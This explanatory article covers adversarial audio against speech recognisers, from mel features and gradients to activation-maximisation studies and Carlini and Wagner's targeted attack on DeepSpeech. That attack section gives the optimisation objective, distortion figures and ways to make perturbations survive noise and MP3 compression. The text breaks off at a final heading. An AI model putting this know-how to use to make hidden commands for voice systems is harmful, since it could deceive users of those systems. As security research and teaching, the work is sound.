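# Why adversarial inputs to speech recognisers do not sound like speech

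## What does a speech recogniser compute, and what is an adversarial input?

A speech recogniser is a model that maps a sound to either one word from a fixed list or a whole transcript. Phones run small recognisers that detect a wake phrase, and larger ones produce captions and transcribe dictation and meetings. Current recognisers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions or billions of adjustable constants called weights. Training sets the weights using recordings paired with transcripts.

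An adversarial input to a speech recogniser is a sound that someone has found by searching for one that makes the recogniser give a wrong or chosen output that a listener would not give. The idea comes from research on images. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines it for any model as an input that an adversary designs to cause an incorrect output. In 2016 researchers made harsh, noisy clips that a recogniser transcribed as phone commands. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, added faint sounds to ordinary recordings to make a recogniser return any sentence they chose.

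### From sound to features

*Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) describes a dataset of 105,829 clips, none longer than a second, in which 2,618 speakers say 35 different words. Each clip is a list of integers between −32,768 and 32,767 that give the air pressure at successive instants, 16,000 of them per second. Capturing a wave takes at least two samples per cycle, so this rate captures frequencies up to 8,000 Hz. A one-second clip of somebody saying "yes" is therefore a list x of 16,000 numbers. Mathematically, x is a point in a space of 16,000 dimensions, and any of its numbers can change without the others. A human throat and mouth cannot produce most of the possible lists.

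Few recognisers work on the raw list of samples. The textbook chapter *Phonetics and Speech Feature Extraction* describes the usual preparation. A program cuts the clip into windows of 25 milliseconds (400 samples) and starts a new one every 10 milliseconds (160 samples), so neighbouring windows overlap and one second gives about 100 of them. The sound hardly changes within a window, so it is reasonable to describe it by the frequencies it contains. A Fourier transform splits the window into pure tones and gives the strength of each. The squares of these strengths form the power spectrum.

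The program then adds up the energy in bands that follow the mel scale, a scale of pitch on which equal steps sound equally far apart to people:

mel(f) = 1127 · ln(1 + f/700)

By this formula, the lower half of the range, from 0 to 4,000 Hz, takes up about three quarters of the scale. The bands are therefore narrow at low frequencies, where vowels differ most, and wide at high ones. The last step takes the logarithm of each band's energy, because hearing responds to ratios of loudness more than to differences. The result is a log mel spectrogram, a grid with time along one side, mel bands along the other, and an energy value in each cell. It drops the exact timing of the waves, so different waveforms can have the same spectrogram.

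Some recognisers use mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which are computed by applying a second transform across the log spectrum of each window. The first 12 values describe the broad shape of the spectrum, which depends on the position of the tongue and lips, and leave out the fine ripple caused by the voice's pitch. The window's total energy is a 13th number. Adding how fast each of the 13 changes, and how fast that rate changes, brings the total to 39.

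| One second of sound as | Approximate count of numbers |
|---|---|
| waveform at 16 kHz | 16,000 |
| log mel spectrogram, 80 bands | 8,000 |
| log mel spectrogram, 128 bands | 12,800 |
| MFCCs with their rates of change | 3,900 |

These numbers, in whatever form the network takes them, are called features. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, which used 80 mel bands. A later version, large-v3, uses 128 (*MT2KD*, 2024). A few models, including HuBERT, do not use a spectrogram and instead learn their first layers directly from the waveform.

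### From features to words

A word classifier ends in one score per word on its list. The softmax function turns the scores S into probabilities:

P(c) = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k), with the sum running over every word k on the list.

Scores of 5, 3 and 1 for three words become about 87%, 12% and 2%. The probabilities always add up to one, so even for a cough or a burst of static, the formula shares out the full 100% among the labels. Designers reduce this problem by adding labels for silence and for unknown words, as in the example code that Warden describes, but these labels share the same 100%. A word's probability can also rise without any increase in its own score, if the other words' scores fall. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013), a study of image classifiers, therefore used the raw scores to search for the picture that gets the highest score from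 a network.

A recogniser of whole sentences cannot keep a list of every possible sentence. One alternative is connectionist temporal classification (CTC), in which the network outputs, for each short frame of sound, a probability for every letter and for a blank symbol. A fixed rule turns a sequence of these symbols, one per frame, into text by merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks. For example, "d i i n n _ n e r r" becomes "dinner", but without the blank it would become "diner". Many sequences produce the same text, so the probability of a transcript is the sum of the probabilities of all the sequences that produce it.

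The other common design is the encoder-decoder. An encoder turns the features into a sequence of vectors, and a decoder produces the text piece by piece, basing each piece on the sound and the text so far. Whisper works this way on 30-second segments. Radford and colleagues call its decoder an "audio-conditional language model", and they trained it to output a special token when a segment contains no speech.

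Both designs are in wide use. In March 2026, the *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a running comparison, included 32 open models with a transformer decoder of Whisper's general type, 26 with CTC and 12 with a large language model as the decoder (hybrids count twice). The lowest average error on short English recordings was 5.42% of words, compared with 7.44% for Whisper large-v3 and 7.40% for the best CTC model. *PazaBench* (2026), a November comparison on African languages, found a negligible difference in character errors between CTC-style models and those built on language models. The older experiments on CTC recognisers therefore concern a type of model still in use, although a weakness in one model may not carry over to another.

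### The gradient with respect to the input

Every step from waveform to score is ordinary differentiable arithmetic. That makes it possible to ask how much the score for "no" would change if sample number 7,214 went up by a tiny amount, and to ask the same about each of the other 15,999 samples. The list of answers is the gradient of the score with respect to the input, written ∇ₓS. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list at once. For a small change δ it gives a good estimate of the new score:

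S(x + δ) ≈ S(x) + ∇ₓS · δ

where the dot means: multiply each sample's change by its gradient value, then add everything up. A step along the gradient raises the score faster than an equally long step in any other direction.

Training uses the same machinery on a different set of numbers. There the recordings stay fixed and the weights θ move, in steps that lower the loss L, a measure of how badly the output fits the correct transcript:

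θ ← θ − η · ∇_θ L

In a search for an adversarial input the weights stay fixed and the sound moves:

x ← x + α · ∇ₓS

Here η and α are step sizes. Simonyan and colleagues explicitly describe this exchange of roles. Training and attacks also differ in scale. Whisper's training took about a million updates, each on 256 segments of audio, and produced one set of weights for all future sounds. Carlini and Wagner's basic attack used at most 5,000 steps to alter one recording.

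A search for an adversarial input can change either the features or the waveform. Soomro, Kanervisto and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debugging Deep Neural Networks by Generating Speech Utterances*, changed the mel spectrogram and needed a separate network, a vocoder, to turn the result into audio. Carlini and Wagner carried the gradient back through the feature computation to the individual audio samples, which earlier work had found difficult, so their method produces a sound file directly.

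### Two kinds of adversarial input

In *Can You Hear Me Now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2022) divide adversarial inputs into "perturbed" and "fooling" ones. They call this division crude, but it is adequate.

To make a perturbed recording, the search adds a perturbation δ to a real sound x, and the model receives x + δ. In *Did you hear that?* (2018), the experimenters took 500 one-word clips from the Speech Commands collection, 50 for each of ten words, and altered each clip nine times, once for each of the other words. For example, they altered a clip of "yes" to make the classifier return "no", then "up", then "down". The classifier was right about 90% of the time on ordinary clips, but it returned the chosen wrong word in 87% of the 4,500 attempts. The starting sound need not be speech, since Carlini and Wagner also began with five-second clips of classical music and obtained transcripts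 of sentences that nobody had spoken.

A fooling input is a sound that listeners hear as noise but the model recognises as speech. Soomro and colleagues trained a classifier on the 35 words of Speech Commands, filled a spectrogram with random values, and used the gradient to adjust those values towards one word at a time. The classifier classified the result as the intended word in 96.8% of runs. Paid listeners, who saw the word in writing as they listened, rated the clarity of a sample of the successful sounds from 1 to 5, where 1 meant completely unclear speech. Only one of the 35 words averaged above 1.5.

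Both examples are targeted: the search aims at one output chosen in advance. An untargeted search accepts any wrong output. The difference is modest for a classifier but large for a transcript, because one misspelt word makes a transcript wrong. Carlini and Wagner dismiss untargeted results of that sort as uninteresting and count a success only when the transcript matches the chosen sentence exactly. Other researchers make the untargeted aim more meaningful by seeking as many wrong words as possible. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) do this by training a perturbation generator to raise the CTC loss on the true transcript, which a recogniser is trained to lower.

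### Measuring the change and the damage

How large is a perturbation? Two norms answer this from the samples alone. The L2 norm adds up the squares and takes the root, and the L-infinity norm is the largest single change:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_N²)

‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δᵢ|

Neither relates the change to the loudness of the speech. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) does, in decibels:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀(‖x‖₂² / ‖δ‖₂²)

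The squared L2 norm of a sound is proportional to its energy. At an SNR of 20 dB, the perturbation has one hundredth of the energy of the speech. Every further 10 dB divides the perturbation's energy by ten.

Suppose the one-second clip has 16,000 samples and a typical (root-mean-square) amplitude of 1,000 units. Its energy is 16,000 × 1,000², or 16 billion, so a perturbation at an SNR of 20 dB has an energy of 160 million. That is enough to change every sample by 100 units, or a single sample by about 12,650. The SNR and the L2 norm are the same either way, but the L-infinity norm differs by a factor of more than a hundred, and a listener would hear a faint steady sound in the first case and a click in the second. No single measure of this kind predicts what people notice. Xie and colleagues prefer SNR because norm limits correspond poorly to audibility, but SNR also ignores masking, in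 which a louder sound can hide a softer one close to it in time and frequency.

Decibel figures in different papers do not always measure the same thing. Carlini and Wagner compare the highest peak of the perturbation with the highest peak of the recording and report the difference as a negative number. Their average of −31 dB in the basic attack on speech means that the perturbation's peak was about one thirty-fifth of the recording's. This is not the same as an SNR of 31 dB, because SNR compares average energy. A constant hiss under a mostly silent recording can be small compared with the recording's peak but much larger compared with its average energy.

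For the damage to a transcript the usual measure is the word error rate (WER):

WER = (substituted + deleted + inserted words) / words actually spoken

*Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a telephone call in which a recogniser turned "left the portable phone upstairs" into "love to portable form of stores". The whole utterance had 13 words, and the output contained six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, so the word error rate (WER) was 10/13, or 76.9%. Insertions can push WER above 100%. WER gives every word equal weight and counts harmless differences of style as errors. It fell by up to half on some datasets when Radford and colleagues standardised the spelling and formatting. WER suits untargeted attacks better than targeted ones, for which the share of outputs that exactly match the target is more informative.

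At an SNR of 20 dB, Xie and colleagues used an adversarial perturbation to raise a recogniser's WER from about 2% to 35.6%. As a control, they used white noise of the same length and level, to separate the effect of the search from the effect of covering up speech. The adversarial perturbation is far from random, since gradients computed through a recogniser shaped it. A fooling input is not random either, because its features match what the classifier has learned to label "yes" closely enough to earn a high score. The structure that makes the model output a word is not the structure of speech, and people who listen to such sounds usually do not hear that word.

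## What sound does a classifier produce when asked for its ideal word?

Soomro and colleagues obtained noise-like sounds for words such as "yes" using activation maximisation, a method that researchers use mainly to study networks, not to attack them. It changes an input by gradient steps until a chosen unit's activation or a class score is as high as possible. Researchers hope that if a network has learned what "left" sounds like, the input with the highest score for "left" will sound like a very clear "left".

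Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, compare the method with a neuroscience experiment of the 1950s. Hubel and Wiesel showed pictures to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired strongly for a bar of light at certain angles. A similar experiment on a speech classifier would feed it many recordings and keep those that score highest. But a recording that scores highly for "left" contains a vowel, a final "t", the speaker's accent and background hiss, and we can't tell from the score which of them raised it. Building the input from scratch avoids this problem because the search adds only what raises the score.

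The search works like the one for adversarial inputs, with h(x), the output of any unit that the experimenter picks, in place of a word's score. The input x starts as random numbers or as the features of a real recording, and the experimenter repeats the step

x ← x + α∇h(x)

until h passes some threshold or the steps run out. The stated goal is the input with the highest h of all. In practice h has a great many peaks, and the steps lead to one of those near the starting point.

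### Why some word always wins

A search from noise can succeed only if the classifier gives high scores to things that are not words. The softmax does nothing to prevent this. Dividing the top and bottom of its formula by exp(S_c) gives

P(c) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(S_k − S_c)), with the sum running over every word k other than c.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If a classifier of 35 words gives one word a score of 12 and every other word a score of 2, the first word gets a probability of 99.8%. It gets the same probability if its score is −3 and the others have −13, although every word then fits badly. No term in the formula measures whether the input x resembles anything in the training recordings. The highest of the 35 probabilities is also always at least 1/35, or about 2.9%.

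The classifier therefore assigns one of its 35 words to every possible spectrogram, but training checks those labels only on recordings. Its labels for all other spectrograms are a by-product of learning to label the recordings.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) found in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that adding a label for rubbish did not stop image classifiers from being fooled. They used an evolutionary search, which makes random changes to an image and keeps those that raise the classifier's confidence. In fewer than 50 rounds, it produced static that a classifier of handwritten digits labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. They then retrained the network with a "fooling images" label, using images from a second kind of evolutionary search that produces more regular patterns. The network learned to label those images correctly, but a new search found others that fooled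 it, even after many rounds of retraining.

The softmax also affects the search itself. The gradient of a word's probability is

∇P(c) = P(c) · (∇S_c − Σ P(k)∇S_k), with the sum now running over all words, c included.

At the start P(c) is usually small, which makes the steps tiny. Near the end P(c) approaches 1 and the bracket shrinks towards zero. Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, ran into the second problem with a network that detects singing in music. Its output probability reached 0 or 1 after very few steps and the search stalled, so they maximised the raw score behind the probability instead. However, a search that raises the raw score of one class can raise that of a similar class even more. Nguyen and colleagues, in their survey, give the example of two kinds of antelope. In speech, "tree"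 and "three", both in Speech Commands, would be an obvious risk. Nguyen and colleagues favour maximising the logarithm of the probability, which removes the factor P(c) in front of the bracket and still takes the competing words into account.

### The experiment on 35 spoken words

Soomro and colleagues wanted a debugging tool that would let them hear what a speech classifier responds to. They trained a convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across its input, on the mel spectrograms of Speech Commands. It classified 82.75% of the test clips correctly. That score was respectable but not leading even for its time, since the winner of a public contest on an earlier version of the dataset had reached 91%.

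They searched in two ways. In the first, the gradient changed the cells of the spectrogram directly. For the second they trained an autoencoder on the same collection. An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder squeezes each spectrogram into a short list of numbers, the latent code, and a decoder rebuilds the spectrogram from it. They kept the decoder G, fed its output to the classifier, and let the search change only the code z:

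z ← z + α∇h(G(z))

where the gradient is taken with respect to z. This search can reach only those spectrograms that the decoder is able to draw.

Each version ran from 10,000 random starting points per word. In a separate experiment, the search began from real test recordings and pushed each one further towards its own word. The experimenters then gave the results to a second classifier, trained separately to the same specifications. They used WaveNet, a neural vocoder that others had trained on another speech collection, to turn spectrograms into sound. The paid listeners gave 3,150 ratings.

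| | Classifier alone | With the decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Searches from noise that reached the chosen word | 96.8% | 92.1% |
| Results that the second classifier also gave that word | 7.6% | 67.5% |
| Words with an average rating above 1.5 out of 5, from noise | 1 of 35 | 23 of 35 |
| Average rating when starting from real recordings | 3.58 | 2.97 |

The second row is the most informative. The second classifier's answers would match the intended words by chance 1 time in 35, or 2.9%. The free search did only slightly better. Nearly everything it found worked on one set of weights but failed on another network of identical design. With the decoder, the rate came close to the first classifier's 82.75% on real speech. It varied considerably by word, and attempts at "up", "tree" and "go" were often classified as other words.

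Agreement between two networks is weak evidence that a sound resembles speech. In 2014, Nguyen and colleagues found that some of their unrecognisable images got at least 99.99% confidence from a second network as well, including when the two networks had different designs. Other images worked only on the network the search had used to make them.

The last row of the table reverses the order because the free search starts from a real "left", which people already understand, and leaves most of it unchanged. The decoder version must pass the recording through the encoder and decoder, which smooth it and add artefacts before the search changes anything. WaveNet itself limited ratings to about 4.0, so the rating of 3.58 is not far below the best possible, but it is a poor measure of the quality of what the search added.

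### Scattered cells and formants

Soomro and colleagues based their explanation on the spectrograms. The free search changed isolated cells, seemingly at random, while the decoder search produced horizontal stripes that looked like formants, the bands of strong energy that resonances of the throat and mouth create. They interpret this to mean that the decoder restricts the search to speech-like structures, while the classifier alone leaves it "free to abuse the full space of possible features".

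This fits how the update works, because the gradient gives each cell its own value and nothing in the formula ties a cell to its neighbours. Speech does tie them, since the windows overlap, a vowel lasts for many windows, and a mouth cannot jump to a new position for a hundredth of a second and back. No speaker therefore produces a spectrogram with one bright cell in a quiet area, and training never tested the classifier on one. A search's feature-space freedom consists of the directions in which it can change an input but real speech never varies.

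The decoder search reached higher activations than the free search, even though it was restricted to spectrograms the decoder can produce. The free search could in principle have reached any of those spectrograms too, so it stopped well short of the maximum, and its output is not strictly the classifier's ideal word. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that this happens because changes to single pixels are slow and uncoordinated, whereas changing one number in a latent code can shift a whole region together.

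The same thing had happened with image classifiers. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images pixel by pixel for a classifier of 1,000 categories, its median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 rounds, although images for 45 categories reached at least 99%. They then evolved small networks that generate regular patterns, with symmetry and repetition, and the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Most people still could not have named the objects. Regularity made the search more effective without making the results recognisable. A speech prior, meaning any constraint or generative model that limits a search to sounds resembling real speech, therefore has to supply the regularities of speech in particular.

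Those patterns also contained features of their assigned classes. The image for "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching on white. Nguyen and colleagues argued that the search only has to produce features that distinguish a class from the others, not all the features that members of the class have. Similarly, a classifier can tell "left" from 34 other words without checking whether the rest of the clip sounds like a person.

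### Whose knowledge does a generated example show?

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method that Soomro and colleagues later applied to speech. Nguyen and colleagues searched the code of a network known to draw realistic pictures, and obtained candles, lipsticks and table lamps that looked almost real. They took this as evidence against the earlier suggestion, which several of them had made themselves, that classifiers learn only distinctive parts and ignore overall shape.

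But the drawing network had learned what pictures look like before the search began. The survey states the problem in terms of probability. The chance of an input x together with a class c splits into two factors, which become a sum under the logarithm:

log p(x, c) = log p(x) + log P(c | x)

The classifier supplies only the second term, the probability of the class given the input. The first term, the plausibility of the input itself, must come from somewhere else. A free search treats every input as equally plausible, so this term has no gradient and drops out. A search through a decoder gets the term from the decoder. If a generated "left" has clean formants, they may reflect something the classifier responds to, or the decoder may produce them for any word. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a stronger prior makes people more likely to attribute the decoder's contribution to the classifier.

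In their 2016 work, Nguyen and colleagues trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary categories and 1,000 altered ones. They cut the altered pictures into quarters and shuffled them for the first classifier, swapped the colours for the second, and blurred the pictures for the third. They then ran the search with the same drawing network as before. For the altered categories, the search produced cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail, which the drawing network had not learned from its own training pictures. They reasonably concluded that the results reflect what the classifier learned, and not just the prior.

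Soomro and colleagues ran no such test, although their decoder needed one more than the 2016 decoder did. It had learned from the same 35 words as the classifier, so almost any sound it generates might resemble one of them. Searching those sounds for one that the classifier labels "left" could therefore find a rough "left" even if the classifier relied on a single odd cue that accompanies the word. They also did not have anyone rate the decoder's output for random codes before any search, which would have shown how much the search contributed. In a speech version of the 2016 test, researchers might train a classifier on ordinary words and words played backwards, then check whether a decoder trained on both kinds of sound produces the right kind for each class.

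The decoder can also hide features that the classifier uses. If the classifier depends on the short burst at the end of "left" and the decoder smooths bursts away, the generated sound will lack that burst. Newer generators produce much cleaner speech than an autoencoder from 2019, which lessens this problem but increases the risk of crediting the classifier with speech quality that comes from the generator.

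The ratings suggest that the decoder made the sounds somewhat more like speech, but they do not show whether people could recognise the words. A word passes the 1.5 mark if slightly more than half of its ratings are 2, "poor", and the rest are 1, the lowest. Even with the decoder, 12 of the 35 words did not pass it, and for the longer commands "forward" and "backward" the decoder did not improve on the free search. The raters also knew the intended word and did not have to say which word they heard.

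The debugging results are weaker still. Soomro and colleagues moved the latent codes of test clips towards their correct words and plotted them in two dimensions. Codes from the same speaker moved apart and codes for the same word moved together, which they call a strong indication that differences between speakers caused many of the errors. But a search for higher word scores would tend to group clips by word whatever had caused the errors, so this pattern does not show that speaker differences were the cause.

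It is better to treat a generated example as a hint to check on real inputs. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a search for pictures that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The pictures showed branches but no birds. The researchers then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network still described a bird. The drawing network could hardly have caused this result, because it did not produce the photograph.

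Even a good generator does not guarantee a realistic result. Mishra and colleagues used a generator that turns 128 numbers into a mel spectrogram of 1.6 seconds of pop music, and searched for numbers that would raise a singing detector's raw score. A hundred small steps changed the music only slightly and raised the score in one case from −0.5 to 5.83, or from 38% to 99.7% as a probability. The results had more harmonic sound, fewer drum hits and less energy below the range of the voice. A thousand steps, each ten times larger, raised the score as high as 78 but left a nearly empty spectrogram with peaks ten times stronger than in real music. They therefore chose the settings whose scores best matched those of the 50 highest-scoring real excerpts, instead of maximising the score.

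### Later attempts on speech models

Activation maximisation has not become a standard tool for speech. In *Introspection for convolutional automatic speech recognition*, Krug and Stober (2018) reported difficulty applying image methods to a network that predicts letters from spectrograms. They instead averaged many real inputs, aligned on the same letter. *Listen to Interpret* (2022) describes 1,500 steps of activation maximisation on the log mel spectrogram for a classifier of everyday sounds, such as a rooster crowing. It concludes that the procedure would need to be much more effective before people could understand its results.

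*Investigating the Invertibility of Multimodal Latent Spaces* (Park, 2025) describes the closest modern counterpart to the free search. Park filled the input of Whisper large-v3 with random values, 128 mel bands by 3,000 frames, and adjusted all 384,000 of them to make the model output "A red apple on a wooden table." Before any adjustment, Whisper transcribed the noise as "you", although it has a way to signal that there is no speech. After 1,500 steps the transcript contained most of the sentence, and after 3,000 steps it was exact. The waveform still looked like chaotic noise. Scores on PESQ, an automatic measure of speech quality whose lowest score is about 1, stayed between 1.02 and 1.11 for three types of sentence and ended no higher than they began.

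So a much larger model, trained on far more data, behaves much like the 2019 classifier when the search has no prior. Park used no listeners, however, and the PESQ scores stop at step 1,000, before the apple sentence had come out correctly. Park's conclusion that Whisper completely lacks the potential to generate coherent audio goes too far, because the image work obtained both unrecognisable static and convincing objects from similar classifiers, depending on the prior.

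Recent work on what Whisper has learned mostly uses real recordings rather than synthesised sound. In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, EllenaR (2023) ran 10,000 two-second clips through the smallest Whisper model and collected those that activated each unit most. Many units in the encoder responded to a single speech sound, such as "m" or "sh". Some of them also responded to other sounds at lower activation levels, so the top clips alone made them look more selective than they were. EllenaR notes that using a fixed set of recordings may bias the results towards that set, and lists optimisation-based visualisation for audio as future work.

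Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026), in *AudioSAE*, took the real-recording approach much further with sparse autoencoders. Unlike the autoencoder of 2019, a sparse autoencoder has a code longer than its input. It rewrites a layer's activations as a list in which almost every number is zero, in the hope that each remaining number, or component, stands for one thing. They trained one for each encoder layer of a small Whisper model and of HuBERT, with 6,144 components, of which about 50 are active at a time. To learn what a component responds to, they listened to the clips that activated it most, averaged the mel spectrograms around those moments, or had other models write a description. These descriptions could be vague, such as "a man is speaking" for a component that responds to the sound "ba".

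In 92% of Whisper's frames, at least one active component carried the label of the speech sound present. This is a lenient test, because about 50 components are active at once. The results for sounds that contain no speech are more informative about the forced choice. Whisper treated about 37% of such clips as speech. Aparin and colleagues cut this to 11% by shifting 100 components, while the word error rate on clean speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. Shifting them three times as far removed nearly all the false detections but raised the error rate on real speech to 98.4%. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) pursues the same idea.

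Image researchers, by contrast, still synthesise inputs. *SALVE* (2025) starts from random pixels and maximises one component of a sparse autoencoder, with penalties for extreme values and roughness. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) searches the latent space of an image generator, starting from a picture that already activates the component. In principle, a similar search could be run on Whisper, but maximising one component may not be enough to produce a whole word. Aparin and colleagues had to remove 1,152 components, about 19% of the total, to erase the spoken letter "A" from the activations.

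## How can a very small change alter the transcript?

Activation maximisation searches for the input with the highest score, whatever it sounds like. Someone who wants to alter a recording without listeners noticing instead needs the quietest perturbation δ that produces a chosen transcript t.

Written as a condition, the recogniser's output for x + δ must equal t. Gradient steps cannot work with that condition directly, because an output with one wrong letter fails it just as completely as an empty output does, so there is no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with the CTC loss ℓ(x + δ, t), which is minus the logarithm of the probability of t and falls gradually as t becomes more likely:

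minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · ℓ(x + δ, t), subject to dB(δ) − dB(x) ≤ τ

The first term is the energy of the perturbation, and the constant c sets the weight of the loss relative to it. The bound τ limits the perturbation's peak relative to the recording's peak, in decibels. Whenever the search finds a δ that works, it lowers τ and continues from there, until it can't find a solution under the tighter bound. Minimising the peak directly tends to make the search oscillate, because the gradient of a maximum acts only on the single largest sample.

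The two terms pull against each other at every sample. Where the bound is not in force, they balance when

δ = −(c/2) · ∇ℓ(x + δ, t)

so the finished perturbation is a scaled copy of the loss gradient. Its shape depends on the recogniser's weights, the recording and the chosen transcript. No term in the objective favours sounds that a voice could make.

### What it took to change DeepSpeech's output

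Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's open-source version of DeepSpeech with full access to its weights. This version is a CTC recogniser with a recurrent network, which processes the frames in order and carries a running state from one to the next. They chose ten wrong transcripts at random for each of the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, a public collection of recordings, and all 1,000 attacks succeeded.

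| Change to the output | Mean peak of δ relative to the recording | As a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Speech to another sentence | −31 dB | 1/35 |
| The same, with a refined loss | −38 dB | 1/79 |
| Speech to 50 characters per second | −18 dB | 1/8 |
| Classical music to a sentence | −20 dB | 1/10 |
| Speech to an empty transcript | below −45 dB | under 1/178 |

Individual perturbations varied widely around the averages. In the basic attack, 95% of them were between −15 and −45 dB, so some had a peak almost a fifth as high as the recording's, while others had a peak less than a hundredth as high.

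If the target is "left" and the output is already "lefk", lowering the CTC loss also makes the first three letters more certain, although only the last one needs to change. The refined loss ignores a letter once it is the most probable symbol in its frame, and gives more weight to letters that are hard to produce. This reduced the distortion by 7 dB on average, but the results were reliable only with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable symbol in each frame. With beam search, which compares many candidate transcripts, the output was often close to the target but not identical.

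Each additional character in the target required about 0.1 dB more distortion, while longer recordings were easier to alter. Carlini and Wagner attribute the second effect to how little distortion it takes to silence speech. A long recording contains many sounds, so the search can produce part of the new transcript by suppressing unneeded sounds and keeping a sequence that nearly matches the target. In a short recording, it has to create characters that were not there.

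Music has no spoken letters to keep, and the search needed 20,000 steps instead of 5,000 and a perturbation about 11 dB higher relative to the original. The 50 characters per second in the table, far faster than anyone speaks, are the most that DeepSpeech can output, because it processes 50 frames per second and outputs at most one character per frame.

These perturbations were fragile. Random noise too weak to change the transcript of an ordinary recording was enough to stop an altered one from producing the chosen transcript, and the attack failed when a loudspeaker played the sound to a microphone. This is to be expected, because the search keeps shrinking δ and so ends just past the point where the output changes. Carlini and Wagner could make the perturbations survive random noise at −30 dB by including such noise in the search, but this made them about 10 dB louder. Making them survive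 MP3 compression added about 15 dB. Each example took roughly an hour on one graphics card of the time, or a few minutes when they made ten at once.

### Direction and size

How can a change with a peak of one thirty-fifth outweigh the speech it is added to? The simplest model of this is a linear score, in which every sample of the waveform has a fixed weight:

S(x) = w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n

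Adding δ changes the score by w · δ. Suppose that no sample may change by more than ε. The largest possible increase comes from raising every sample that has a positive weight by ε and lowering every sample that has a negative weight by ε. Every product wᵢδᵢ is then positive, and the total is

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_n|) = ε‖w‖₁

Now draw each δᵢ at random, with every value between −ε and ε equally likely. About half the products are positive and half negative, so they mostly cancel. Each δᵢ has a variance of ε²/3, and variances of independent numbers add, which makes the typical (root-mean-square) shift

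ε · √((w₁² + w₂² + … + w_n²)/3) = ε‖w‖₂/√3

If all n weights have the same magnitude a, then ‖w‖₁ = na and ‖w‖₂ = a√n, so the aligned shift is √(3n) times the random one. For a one-second clip with n = 16,000 samples, that ratio is about 219.

Suppose each weight is 0.0001 or −0.0001 and ε is 10 units on the 16-bit scale. The aligned change raises the score by 16,000 × 10 × 0.0001 = 16. Random noise with the same bound typically moves it by 0.07, up or down. To match the aligned change, the noise would need 219 times the amplitude, which is about 47 dB louder.

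By the same arithmetic, speech with a typical amplitude of 1,000 units contributes about 12.6 to the score if its samples agree with the weights only by chance. A perturbation a hundred times smaller contributes 16. Speech that fits the weights well contributes more, but a speaker can't set the sign of every sample to suit the weights, as the search does for all 16,000 samples of the perturbation.

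The advantage is large only when the score depends on many samples. The ratio is √3 · ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, where w is the vector of weights on the n samples, and it reaches its maximum of √(3n) only when all the weights have the same magnitude. If only one sample had a nonzero weight, the ratio would be √3, or about 1.7.

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a related result for changes measured by the L2 norm. To alter the label of a linear classifier in d dimensions, a random change must be about √d times longer than the shortest adversarial one, or about 126 times longer when d is 16,000. The factor of √3 is absent because this comparison is between changes of equal energy, whereas an aligned change that uses the full ±ε has three times the energy of uniform noise with the same bound. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) gives a 2,500-dimensional example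 in which a linear classifier withstands random noise at least 15 times larger than the adversarial change that alters its label.

The 2016 theorem also covers searches restricted to m randomly chosen directions in the d-dimensional input space. The perturbation must then be about √(d/m) times longer. Restricting a search to 1% of the dimensions therefore makes the perturbation only about ten times longer, which is less protection than one might expect.

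### Where the linear picture stops holding

In a deep network, the gradient takes the place of the fixed weights, and it changes as the sound changes. Carlini and Wagner tested how far the linear estimate holds. They moved one recording in the direction given by the signs of its gradient, the aligned change described above, and compared this with moving it equally far towards an adversarial input they had already found. The loss at first fell faster along the signs of the gradient but soon levelled off, while in the other direction it kept falling until the transcript matched the target. They attribute this difference to the MFCC computation and the many recurrent steps, both of which are strongly nonlinear.

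In that example the transcript was correct only when the loss was below 10. A loss of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The target can be chosen at such a low probability because it only has to be more probable than any other single transcript, and there are so many possible transcripts that none may have a high probability.

A single step did produce untargeted errors, but an iterative search produced them with less distortion. Carlini and Wagner conclude that linearity does not hold for audio, and they are right about the whole path from a recording to a chosen sentence. Over short distances, though, the linear estimate is still useful, and every step of their search relies on it. The linear argument explains why an aligned change is so much more powerful than a random one, but the figure of 219 is not a prediction for a real recogniser. Researchers also disagree on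 whether near-linearity is the main reason networks are vulnerable.

### Random noise as a control

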